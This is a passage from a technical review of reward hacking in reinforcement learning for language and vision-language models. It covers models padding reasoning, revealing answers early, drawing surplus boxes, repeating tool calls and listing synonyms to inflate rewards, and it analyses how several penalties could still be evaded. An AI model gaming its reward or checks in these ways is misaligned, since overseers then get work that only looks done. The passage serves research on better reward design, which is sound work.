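They also tried a better check on chart questions, replacing the keyword terms with a judge model that looked at the image and rated whether it supported the response's claims. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% without the evidence check to 8.5% with it. The task changed as well as the verifier, although they present this as a test in which only the verifier changed. The judge used in training also measured the hacking rate, so a policy that had only learned this judge's preferences would have improved too. Human graders or an unrelated judge could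 distinguish that from a real reduction in hacking.

The NRFR exceeded the RHR in several settings, which Yao and colleagues take as proof that reinforcement learning created new failures. However, the NRFR does not account for whether the old response to the same prompt had also failed, so some of these failures may be old ones that now earn more reward. The judge's scores for old and new responses are stronger evidence. On a scale of 0 to 10, they fell by an average of 0.98 points for the 2B model under R1. R1 was deliberately lopsided, so the drop shows how policies respond to such a reward, not how often designers write one.

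In a more extreme test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for the rest, with deductions for length. GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53%. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, had rates of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, but its lower rate may only mean that it had moved less towards the refusal sentence when training stopped. That sentence maximises the reward under all three methods, and GRPO's reward rose the slowest.

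### Answers before reasoning

Multiple-choice questions make reasoning easy to skip, because the model can just pick a letter. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3B model on questions from medical licensing exams. A response scored −1 if its format was invalid, 0 if the answer was wrong and 1 if it was right. The model first learned the format, then learned to reason more concisely. Later it began to open its reasoning with the answer and cut the rest short. It then started writing its step-by-step reasoning before the tag that opens the reasoning section, leaving little more than the conclusion inside. By the end it had mostly moved the reasoning back, though some of the shortcuts remained.

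Writing the explanation after the answer is more serious than reasoning outside the tags. Reasoning outside the tags is still readable and can still help the model find the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't help unless the model changes its mind. Yet the model's accuracy did not obviously suffer. It matched a model trained directly on the correct answers, and beat it by about eight percentage points on health questions from another benchmark. But if the designers want doctors to be able to check the reasoning, the model failed at part of its task. Adly and colleagues note about their own medical model that a reward based on the chosen letter gives the same score to sound reasoning and a lucky guess.

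Zhang and colleagues tried penalising early answers, but the model found other wordings that gave the answer away. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, therefore compared meanings instead of exact words, and added a second penalty for misplaced reasoning. Their total reward is

*R* = 1.0 × *R*<sub>binary</sub> − 0.5 × *P*<sub>answer</sub> − 0.3 × *P*<sub>structural</sub>

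The first term is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, although that is the case in which a model could be rewarded despite ignoring the format.

For *P*<sub>answer</sub>, a small language model turns the text between the reasoning tags into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for each of a list of giveaway phrases, such as "the correct answer is". The program then finds the highest similarity between the reasoning's vector and any phrase's vector, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The penalty equals this similarity if it exceeds a threshold and is zero otherwise. *P*<sub>structural</sub> is a fixed penalty applied when too many words come before the opening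 tag. The reported thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6 for similarity and 40 to 50 for words.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3B models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another benchmark. The table compares them with models fine-tuned without the penalties.

| Model and test | Accuracy, without → with | Hacking rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same source | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
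| Llama, other benchmark | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen, same source | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen, other benchmark | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |

With 200 questions, the standard error of each difference is about three to five percentage points. Only the two falls in Qwen's hacking rate are clearly larger than chance would explain. For Llama, the penalties had no reliable benefit, and on the other benchmark both figures got worse.

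The hacking rate is also a weak test because it uses the same detectors as the penalties. A policy that learned to reveal the answer in wording the detector missed would appear to have improved. The answer penalty also had almost nothing to correct, since at most 1% of responses revealed the answer early without the new reward, compared with 0% with it. The share of responses with too much text before the tags was 13% without the new reward and 2% with it. Human raters preferred the new Llama responses, but they were comparing them with responses from the original model without any fine-tuning, so their preference doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

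A policy can get around each penalty. The answer detector compares the whole passage with short phrases, so a policy could state the answer at once and add enough filler to bring the similarity below the threshold. It may also penalise brief, sound reasoning that ends with "the correct answer is". Even when the detector works, the penalty may be too small. At a similarity of 0.8 it subtracts 0.4, which leaves a right answer with 0.6, still more than a wrong answer receives after honest reasoning.

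The structural penalty allows several dozen words before the tags and ignores anything after them. The penalty is fixed, so a 500-word preamble is penalised no more than a 60-word one. Neither penalty requires any reasoning. A response with a bland remark about the patient between the tags, followed by the right letter, receives the full point and would not be counted in the reported hacking rate.

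### Rewards for longer reasoning

If a policy leaves its reasoning empty, designers can reward it for writing more. The earliest attempts to do this with reasoning models soon had problems. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a reward intended to make a model reason longer about problems it could not yet solve. The reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as the response grew longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 towards 0. A response that reached the length limit scored −10.

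In one set-up, the reward followed a cosine curve as response length increased, up to a limit of 14,336 tokens. A wrong answer of 7,168 tokens scored −5, and one of 10,752 tokens scored about −1.5. A model that could not solve a problem could therefore gain about 3.5 points by writing 50% more text, whatever the text contained. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches.

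Yeo and colleagues responded by deducting 0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and can assign credit to individual tokens, and found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than making one deduction for the whole response. Benchmark scores improved and responses became shorter. But when accuracy was low, more answers fell under the part of the reward that favours length, and the repetition penalty had to be stronger. A penalty strong enough for easy problems may therefore be too weak for hard ones. A model can also avoid the penalty by changing one word in every 40, because the check only catches exact matches.

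*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simpler reward that failed in a different way. It gave 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the response's length as a share of the maximum. A wrong answer earned at most 0 and a right one at least 1, so no wrong answer could outscore a right one. Even so, responses grew longer, more of them hit the limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell.

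Another version rewarded words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", up to 20 per response. Of the approaches tested for encouraging longer reasoning, only this one did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The cap probably helped, because a policy can earn the full reward by inserting 20 of these words without filling its whole response with them. For the same reason, a full score on this term is poor evidence that the model verified anything.

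In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) used a length reward to train small vision-language models to explain their answers about charts. The reward was 1 for responses between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 otherwise. Some models that normally wrote short explanations padded their responses with newlines or repeated the same step. This usually happened early in training, and a policy that converged on this behaviour might never recover.

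To fix this, they raised the target in steps, giving half the reward from 100 tokens and the full reward only above 150. A model that usually writes 80 tokens can then earn something by adding 20, instead of having to add another 70 at once. They also gave no length reward to responses with more than five newlines in a row. The steps reduce the incentive for sudden padding, but more than 150 tokens of filler can still earn the full length reward, and the newline rule does not catch repeated sentences.

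*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) combines a length reward with a reward for varied wording. The wording reward is 1 if no three-word or three-token sequence repeats and falls to 0 if all of them do, which removes the gain from copying. The length reward is sin(π*L* / 2*L*<sub>best</sub>), where *L* is the length of the reasoning and *L*<sub>best</sub> is the target. It peaks at the target and falls to zero at twice that length, but the sine function later rises again, so without a separate limit, reasoning five times as long as the target would earn the full reward.

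Varied filler is harder to detect than repetition. Adly and colleagues combined Yeo and colleagues' length reward with a penalty on repeated three-word sequences. At about step 526, their model began adding meaningless phrases and putting asterisks around nearly every word, which the penalty did not prevent. The model recovered as training continued. Adly and colleagues describe this as a period of general instability, so the model may not have been exploiting the length term.

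Reward terms that check the content of the reasoning are harder to satisfy with filler. Sinha and colleagues also rewarded their model for identifying the type of chart and reconstructing its data table, which a program can compare with the true table cell by cell. Another term scored how similar in meaning the reasoning steps were to reference steps. The accompanying table shows accuracy on PlotQA, which resembles the training data, and on EvoChart, which does not.

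| Training reward | PlotQA | EvoChart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format and length | 56.2% | 38.9% |
| Also chart type and data table | 76.2% | 51.7% |
| Also similarity to reference reasoning | 78.7% | 53.4% |

The original model scored 80.5% and 48.7% when it answered without reasoning. Training with only the first three terms therefore produced a model that wrote explanations but answered less accurately on both benchmarks. Most of the recovery came with the terms for chart type and data table. The comparison does not isolate the length term, so it cannot show how much of the initial loss was due to padding. The similarity term can also reward a step that quotes the wrong number from a chart, because the step can still closely resemble the reference.

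## Predicting too many objects, and the count penalty that stopped it

An object detector can find more of the objects in an image by drawing more boxes. Whether this raises its reward depends on how much the reward deducts for wrong boxes. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem in April 2025, when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on open-vocabulary detection, where the prompt describes in ordinary words what to look for, such as "tennis racket" or "person doing yoga". The model replies with a labelled box for each object it finds, or with "None" if it finds nothing.

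Each prompt also included one to three descriptions from other training examples, so that the model would learn to recognise when something was absent. The reward was a format term plus the mean average precision (mAP) of the model's boxes, calculated with the official scoring program for COCO, a standard detection benchmark.

### Why extra boxes cost nothing

When the COCO scorer grades a single image, it averages only over the categories that the image contains. Suppose the prompt lists a dog, a swan and an apple, but the image shows only a dog. If the policy draws a box for each, the scorer ignores the swan and apple boxes, and the policy scores 1 if its dog box is right, the same as if it had drawn only that box. A box for a doubtful description could therefore raise the reward if the object was there and could not lower it if the object was absent, so training pushed the model to predict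 every category in the prompt.

The same scorer gives a different result on a whole benchmark because it pools the images. Every category has true objects somewhere in the pool, so a swan box in a picture without swans counts as a false positive. Predicting too many objects could therefore raise the policy's training reward while lowering its benchmark score, even though both used mAP.

Surplus boxes also did little to lower the reward in categories that the image did contain. Om AI Lab notes in a post about its project that mAP barely penalises false positives. Every box here received a confidence of 1, so the ranking that mAP relies on could be arbitrary. Wrong boxes ranked after the last right one do not lower average precision. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the model drew many boxes several times each, some right and some wrong, and still received a fairly high mAP.

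Shen and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero for the detection runs. GRPO usually includes this penalty to discourage the policy from moving far from the original model. Om AI Lab had found that removing it made responses longer and led to redundant boxes early in training. When the reward was AP50, the version of average precision that accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, response length rose dramatically, especially without the KL penalty.

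*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), an earlier post from the project, describes a milder case from before the team tried setting the KL penalty to zero. After training on COCO with mAP as the reward, the number of responses of 3,000 tokens or more rose from 281 to 534, and the average length of the rest grew from 140 to 241 tokens. The model's benchmark score barely changed, from 23.7 to 23.5. The training data also differed between the two cases, but the result suggests that the KL penalty may limit the damage without removing the incentive to draw more boxes.

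### The count penalty and its effect

Shen and colleagues responded by multiplying mAP by the count penalty introduced earlier. With *n* true objects and *k* predicted boxes, the accuracy reward becomes

*R* = min(1, *n*/*k*) × mAP

This reward is called odLength, although it counts boxes rather than tokens. In the dog example, drawing all three boxes now earns one third instead of 1.

Some summaries print max instead of min, which would make the problem worse. With max, a list of 20 boxes would not be penalised. If an image held five dogs, a single correct box would have an mAP of 0.2, and the factor would multiply that by five, so finding one dog would score as much as finding all five.

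The rewards were compared on two benchmarks, filtered COCO and OVDEval. Filtered COCO leaves out categories with more than ten boxes, because vision-language models tend to miss objects in crowded scenes. Its prompts always list all 80 COCO categories. OVDEval tests more complex descriptions and includes misleading ones. It uses a variant of average precision that redundant boxes cannot inflate. The scores below are out of 100.

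| Training reward | mAP, filtered COCO | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| odLength | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Without the count penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse on both benchmarks. Precision fell by about ten points, and the extra boxes did not improve recall. With the penalty, the model also beat one trained on the correct answers with supervised fine-tuning, which scored 18.5 and 26.50.

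The count penalty helped a great deal in every version of the results, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The paper's text gives the odLength model a precision of 57.57, not 67.34. Om AI Lab reports that the new reward raised scores from 11.4 to 18.8 on filtered COCO and from 12.0 to 30.2 on OVDEval. The KL penalty was also off for detection, so these runs do not show how much the count penalty adds when the KL penalty is on.

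The gain on OVDEval was also uneven. The overall score is the average of five groups of tests, and the group for celebrities, logos and landmarks accounts for 5.1 of the 5.55 points that the odLength model gained over the original. The celebrity score rose from 13.2 to 55.0. The score for descriptions of relationships also rose, but the score for position fell from 47.9 to 42.9 and the score for negation from 38.7 to 37.7. However, the odLength model did better on every test than the model trained on plain mAP, as would be expected if the penalty mainly repaired damage caused by the reward.

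The penalty also seems to have changed how the model reasoned. In an example from Om AI Lab, the prompt contains eight descriptions, three of which fit a picture of a tennis player. The trained model first writes that only the tennis-related objects are present, then outputs three boxes. Shen and colleagues call this the "OD aha moment" (OD stands for object detection). No reward term directly encouraged this check, but checking helps the policy avoid surplus boxes, which now lower the reward. Shen and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with selected examples, so it is hard to know how common it was.

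### When one more guess is worth making

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see if plain recall replaces mAP. Let *h* be the number of hits, meaning true objects that the boxes find, each counted once. Recall is *h*/*n*, and multiplying it by min(1, *n*/*k*) gives

*R* = *h* / max(*n*, *k*)

The reward equals recall if the policy draws no more boxes than there are objects, and precision, *h*/*k*, if it draws more. It is therefore always the lower of the two.

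Suppose the policy draws one more box, which has probability *p* of finding a new object. While *k* is below the true count *n*, the average reward goes from *h*/*n* to (*h* + *p*)/*n*, so the extra box cannot lower it. Once *k* has reached *n*, the average reward goes from *h*/*k* to (*h* + *p*)/(*k* + 1), which is an improvement only if *p* is greater than *h*/*k*, the average chance that a box already on the list is right.

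Suppose a GRPO group has eight rollouts for an image with three objects. Seven rollouts draw three boxes each and find two of the objects. The eighth draws 20 boxes and finds all three. If the reward is recall, the seven score 0.67 and the eighth scores 1. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so the update makes long lists of boxes more probable. With the count penalty, the eighth scores only 3/20, or 0.15, while the others still score 0.67. This reverses the signs of the advantages, so the update makes long lists less probable.

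The break-even point depends on how good the list already is. If a list of three boxes has two hits, a fourth box is worth adding only if it is more than 67% likely to be right, but if a list of 20 boxes has two hits, the next box needs only a better than 10% chance. The reward therefore does little to discourage another bad guess in a poor list, although the list's total reward is so low that training will favour shorter lists if the policy ever samples them.

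The calculation so far treats *n* as known, but the policy receives only the image. Suppose the image clearly shows three objects and a blurred shape that may be a fourth. Drawing a box around the shape raises the reward from 3/4 to 1 if it is an object and lowers it from 1 to 3/4 if it is not. The possible gain equals the possible loss, so the policy should draw the box only if the shape is more likely than not to be an object, whereas with recall alone it should always draw the box.

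The penalty has less effect when the policy has no good guesses. If every box has a 5% chance of finding a new object, the average reward is 0.05 whether the policy draws three boxes or 20. The expected number of hits grows in proportion to the number of boxes, which is the divisor, so the penalty doesn't discourage extra guesses.

Unlike recall, average precision depends on the order of the boxes. If the three objects belong to one category and three of the 20 boxes are right, average precision is 1 when the right boxes come first and about 0.10 when they come last. Plain mAP penalises wrong boxes only when they come before right ones. The count penalty applies regardless of order, reducing these scores to 0.15 and 0.016.

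It also makes the policy a little more cautious than the version based on recall. If the first two boxes are right and the third is wrong, a fourth needs an 89% chance of being right to be worth adding, instead of 67%, because a correct box adds less to average precision when it comes late.

### Matching each box to one object

A reward that counts hits needs a rule for duplicates, since 20 copies of one correct box should not count as 20 hits. *VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each predicted box with at most one true object, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the set of pairs with the best total score. Each pair with an IoU above 0.5 adds 1/max(*n*, *k*) to the reward, where *n* is the number of true boxes and *k* the number of predicted ones. These add up to *h*/max(*n*, *k*), the formula derived above, so the count penalty is built into the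 division.

VisionReasoner divides two other terms in the same way. One checks whether a box's coordinates are close to the true ones, and the other does the same for the object's centre point. A perfect list earns 3 across the three terms. If the policy adds 17 wrong boxes to a perfect list of three, each term falls to 3/20 and the total to 0.45.

After training on about 7,000 examples, the 7B model's average precision on COCO rose from 29.2 to 37.7, and its object-counting accuracy on one test rose from 53.1% to 70.7%. It is unclear how much the division contributed, because the paper's ablation study measures the speed of the matching but doesn't compare training with and without the division. *VideoSeg-R1* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reuses the reward for finding objects in video.

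VisionReasoner also has a "non-repeat" reward, which applies to the model's reasoning rather than its boxes. The program splits the reasoning into sentences and gives 1 point if none repeat. In a test with 2,000 training examples, this term improved results on several datasets and shortened the reasoning. A policy could still earn the point while drawing the same box 20 times, so the protection against duplicate boxes comes from the matching.

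In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared matching with a simpler rule that pairs predictions with true objects in the order they are listed. Under the simpler rule, a correct list in a different order can receive almost no reward. The model scored 31.9 in average precision on COCO with matching and 23.5 without it. On two counting tests, the difference was one point or less.

Their formula differs from VisionReasoner's because it divides the matched score by the number of predictions alone. This penalises surplus boxes but not missed objects, so a policy could get full marks by predicting only one box it is confident in. The remaining terms therefore have to reward finding every object. The table below compares different divisors for an image with three objects, assuming every box is either exactly right or completely wrong.

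| Answer | Recall, *h*/*n* | Precision, *h*/*k* | *h*/max(*n*, *k*) | F1 | Average of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes, 3 right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 boxes, 2 right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 box, right | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 boxes, 3 right | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

*DIP-R1* (2025) combines precision with recall because a precision-only reward can score a cautious answer and a more complete one equally. Yu and colleagues add a term based on F1 and a penalty for missed objects. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training images, average precision was 20.2 with rewards for format, overlap and category. Adding the F1 term raised it to 27.6, and the penalty for missed objects raised it to 28.1. Since the formula already penalised surplus boxes, the F1 term probably helped mainly by encouraging the model to find more objects,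 but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) also uses an F1-style reward. Under F1, an extra box is worth adding whenever its chance of being right exceeds *h*/(*n* + *k*), which is half the current F1. For a list of three boxes with two hits, the threshold is 33%, compared with 67% under *h*/max(*n*, *k*). But unlike *h*/max(*n*, *k*), F1 lowers the reward for a wrong box even when the list is shorter than the true count.

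The last column corresponds to a "completeness" score that *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* combines with a measure of box accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is the share of predicted boxes that are wrong, this equals the average of precision and recall. It only weakly discourages extra boxes, since a policy that finds every object scores above 0.5 however many wrong boxes it adds. The combined reward scored 27.5, compared with 27.4 for average precision alone.

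### What the count penalty leaves open

The penalty requires the true number of objects, so it depends on complete annotations. Suppose an image shows five dogs but the annotators marked only three. Under the recall version of the reward, a policy that correctly detects all five receives 3/5, while one that detects only the marked dogs receives 1. Training then teaches the policy to leave out real objects. Shen and colleagues list complete annotation among the advantages of their training data.

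Training the same model on COCO instead lowered its score on filtered COCO to 12.6 and its precision to 48.43, both below the original model's. Shen and colleagues suggest that COCO's one-word categories are too simple to teach careful reasoning, while Om AI Lab suspects that the model had already learned what it could from COCO. If this comparison also used the odLength reward, a count penalty alone does not guarantee high precision.

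Larger models gained much more in precision than in recall:

| Model | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 56.1% → 67.3% | 33.8% → 43.8% |
| 7B | 54.7% → 74.5% | 33.4% → 41.2% |
| 32B | 57.3% → 74.0% | 47.6% → 48.7% |

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which makes the models more conservative. The break-even calculation supports them, since a policy that is only 40% sure of an object does better by leaving it out. That is a poor rule if missing an object is worse than raising a false alarm, as it may be in a medical scan. The comparison at 7B and 32B is with the original models, not with models trained without the penalty, so it does not show how much the penalty reduced recall.

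The count factor itself does not penalise lists that are too short. *Artemis* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with min(*n*, *k*)/max(*n*, *k*), which also falls when the policy draws too few boxes. It multiplies this ratio by the share of true objects found and by a base score that includes F1. Suppose an image holds four objects and every matched box is perfect. A policy that finds all four but draws eight boxes scores 0.44, while one that draws only two boxes, both correct, scores 0.22. The recall version of odLength gives both 0.5. *Artemis* penalises omissions more heavily than surplus boxes because omissions lower all three factors.

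Sun and colleagues do not apply the count penalty to the reasoning that comes before the answer when the model has to find one particular object. In that reasoning, the model lists labelled boxes as evidence, and the reward adds up weights for the true objects it finds, with nothing deducted for wrong boxes. They observed that the model tended to list many candidates, so they counted a box only if its IoU was at least 0.8 and its label closely matched the reference.

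*Vision-R1* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly raises the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.75 partway through training, partly to prevent reward hacking. Stricter thresholds make a careless guess less likely to succeed, but if wrong boxes aren't penalised, even a guess with a 1% chance of success raises the expected reward.

The odLength penalty also counts boxes in total, not by category. If an image contains five people and the policy finds two, it can add three boxes labelled "swan" without lowering its reward, because the total is still five and the scorer ignores categories absent from the image. A separate count for each category would penalise the swan boxes.

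An image that contains none of the requested objects also needs a separate rule. If the policy draws any boxes, the factor is zero, but if it correctly draws none, the formula divides zero by zero and mAP has no category to average over. *VD-DeepStack* (2026), which trains a model to find defects in images, gives credit for valid structure only if the model draws no boxes on a normal image and at least one on a defective image. Another term takes account of missed and false-positive boxes.

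Penalising repetition is a less exact way to shorten a list, because a correct answer may need repeated labels. A picture of four plastic chairs needs four boxes with the same label. When *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* added a penalty for repeated sequences in the list of boxes, precision rose from 76.95% to 77.08% and recall fell from 59.11% to 57.98%. These changes are small, but they are consistent with the penalty also discouraging some correct boxes.

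Designers can count other things in the same way, as *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) does with emotion words. But a count does not limit the size of each item, so a policy may still gain by drawing oversized boxes if the overlap term allows it.

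## Recall terms in text: extra labels, tool calls, critiques and claims

A detector rewarded only for recall is never penalised for drawing extra boxes. The same problem arises in text whenever the policy produces a list and the reward measures only how much of a reference list it covers. The items may be database queries, emotion words, points in a critique or sentences in a medical answer. The tasks differ mainly in how easily a program can recognise a surplus item.

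### Calling tools until the budget runs out

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions with outside tools, such as one that looks up a compound's identifier and another that returns its molecular weight. On each turn, the model writes brief reasoning and a tool call, and a server runs the call and returns the result. This continues until the model writes an answer or reaches the limit of 16 turns. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average.

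One reward was plain recall, the share of reference calls that the policy made with the right tool and arguments. After 100 training steps, Qwen-2.5-7B made 18.33 calls per question, which exceeds the 16-turn budget, presumably because some turns contained more than one call. Recall reached 98.25%, but precision was 19.70%. In 97% of episodes, the policy ran out of budget without answering. A missing answer counts as wrong, so accuracy was at most 3%, compared with 54% before training.

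About half of the calls repeated a tool that the policy had already used. This makes sense because the reward counted a reference call only if its arguments matched, so repeating a tool with different arguments gave the policy another chance to score. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the policy lost no reward by never giving one.

F1 removes the incentive, as an example with three reference calls shows:

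| Calls made | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, both right | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3, all right | 1 | 1 |
| 18, including the 3 right ones | 1 | 0.29 |

Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards based on F1. Under all of them the policy made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, rarely repeated a tool and always finished. When the reward was F1 over tools and arguments, precision was 94.33% and recall 89.98%, both higher than before training. Recall was 8 points lower than under the recall reward, and precision was 75 points higher. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, made too many calls even before training, with a precision of 36.70%. The same F1 reward raised this to 95.31%, and recall rose too.

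Dariani and colleagues conclude that a single precision term is enough to prevent the problem. The comparison changed only the reward, so the evidence for this task is good. But the task suits F1 unusually well, because a program can compare each call with the reference exactly and the reference contains every call the question needs. F1 would still penalise a sensible call outside the chain, such as one that checks a value in another way.

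Also rewarding the answer did not help. In one of the three F1 rewards, half the score was the share of reference results that appeared verbatim in the final answer. Only 57% of the numerical results matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the policy often lost reward for harmless rounding. This reward was the least stable of the three. The answer term also measures only recall, so an answer that listed every number the tools had returned could get full marks on it.

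### Synonyms that cost nothing

F1 does not penalise surplus items if the scoring program merges them before counting. This happened in *AffectGPT-RL*, which trains a model to name a person's emotions in a video clip without restricting its choice of words. Different words can describe the same feeling, so the program groups them in three stages. It reduces "happier" and "happiness" to "happy", replaces synonyms such as "joyful" with a single word, and then maps each word to a broader category using an emotion wheel, a chart of specific emotions grouped under basic ones. It then removes duplicates, calculates F1 on the remaining categories and averages the result over five wheels.

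Suppose the true emotions are happiness and surprise. The answer "happy, surprised" scores 1. The answer "happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted, surprised, amazed" also scores 1 if its six words reduce to the same two categories. Adding "sad" lowers the score to 0.8 because it adds a wrong category. Adding "gloomy" and "miserable" as well doesn't lower the score further, as long as they fall into the same category as "sad".

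Perfect synonyms do not raise the score either. But the policy cannot reliably predict how the program will group a word, and the five wheels group words differently. A near-synonym does not lower the score on any wheel where it merges with a word already in the list, and on another wheel it may match a true label that the list had missed. Adding words therefore carries little risk and may raise the score, and the trained model wrote long lists of them. An earlier version of *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also removed the KL penalty because it was limiting performance, which may have let the lists grow longer.

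### Three penalties on surplus words

*AffectGPT-RL* multiplies the F1 score by a factor that depends on *n*, the number of true labels, and *k*, the number of predicted words. The factor is 1 if *k* is at most *n*. For longer lists, the paper compares three versions:

*P*₁ = 1 / (*k* − *n* + 1)

*P*₂ = *n* / *k*

*P*₃ = log *n* / log *k*

*P*₂ is the same as the count factor in odLength. All three factors use the word count from before the program merges synonyms, so padding a list now lowers the reward. With three true labels and six predicted words, the factors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61.

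The paper describes the penalties as progressively looser from *P*₁ to *P*₃. This is correct when there are at least three true labels, but not always when there are fewer:

| True labels | Predicted words | *P*₁ | *P*₂ | *P*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so when a clip has one true label, *P*₃ is zero for any answer with more than one word. If the only label is "happy", the answer "happy, joyful" gets no reward under what should be the mildest penalty. If every rollout for such a clip contains at least two words, they all score zero and their accuracy gives the policy no training signal. Adding 1 inside both logarithms would fix this. The factor for one label and two words would then be 0.63, and *P*₃ would be looser than *P*₂ for any number of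 labels.

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the test score only slightly. The score was 62.52 before reinforcement learning, 68.39 after it with no penalty, and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the penalties. Averages over three runs were 67.74 for *P*₁, 68.05 for *P*₂ and 68.00 for *P*₃, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.33, so the difference between *P*₂ and *P*₃ is too small to show which is better.

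The test score uses the same metric as the reward, so it also ignores synonyms and cannot show what is wrong with the longer lists. The unpenalised policy's small lead is therefore weak evidence that the penalties did harm. The penalties make the lists shorter and more readable, but the paper reports only whether each policy's outputs were overlong, not how much they shrank.

Lian and colleagues recommend *P*₂ or *P*₃ because *P*₁ led to what they call reward degradation. A plausible reason is that *P*₁ halves the reward for a single extra word, however many labels are correct. Suppose a clip has four true labels, each in its own category. A policy that finds all four and adds one wrong word has an F1 of 0.89, which *P*₁ cuts to 0.44. A policy that names only three of the four gets 0.86. Under *P*₁, one extra word therefore lowers the reward far more than one missing emotion does. Under *P*₂,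 the list with the extra word gets 0.71.

The penalties did not entirely stop the model from listing too many emotions. On four sentiment analysis tests, where the label is essentially positive or negative, *AffectGPT-RL* scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below the model it was built on. The paper attributes the drop partly to the model's tendency to list nuanced emotions where one simple label would do.

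### Rubrics that reward only coverage

When a question has no single right answer for a program to check, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care". A language model grades which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward measures recall. In RubricHub, the collection of rubrics used in the paper, about 90% of the criteria require something to be present and only about 9% require something to be absent.

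They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on more than 12,000 medical questions with this reward. The model met more of the criteria, but its responses became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Without seeing the rubric, GPT-5.4, a stronger model, preferred the new responses to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. The trained model also did slightly worse on criteria about what to leave out.

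Their alternative, FORK, adds a precision term. The grader first splits the response into units of roughly one sentence, then marks which sentences help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among its sentences. A sentence's total credit is the sum of its shares from all the criteria. The grader then chooses a threshold for the response, and sentences at or above it count as necessary. It also judges separately whether each sentence is factually correct. With *m* sentences,

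precision = (1/*m*) × Σ *NᵢCᵢ*

where *Nᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is necessary and *Cᵢ* is 1 if it is correct, and both are otherwise 0. FORK combines precision with the rubric's recall in an F-beta score:

*F*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight.

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, A, B and C. A response of six correct sentences contains one sentence on A, four that all make the point B requires, and one that meets no criterion. The sentence on A gets a credit of 1, the four on B get 0.25 each, and the last gets 0. If the threshold is 0.5, only the sentence on A is necessary. Precision is 1/6, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.27. If the policy keeps only the sentence on A and one of the four on B, recall stays the same, precision rises to 1 and F1 rises to 0.80.

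This strongly deters repetition because all four sentences on B lose their credit, including the one that would have been enough. It could also penalise a response when a criterion needs four sentences, unless the grader sets a lower threshold for that response.

### What the precision term achieved

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several other rewards. OnlineRubrics adds new criteria during training, based on differences between the current model's responses and the original model's. Another reward adds two general criteria to each rubric, requiring the response to be free of unnecessary content and factually correct. A third drops the rubric score and asks the grader whether it prefers the new response to the original model's. These are the results on the medical test set:

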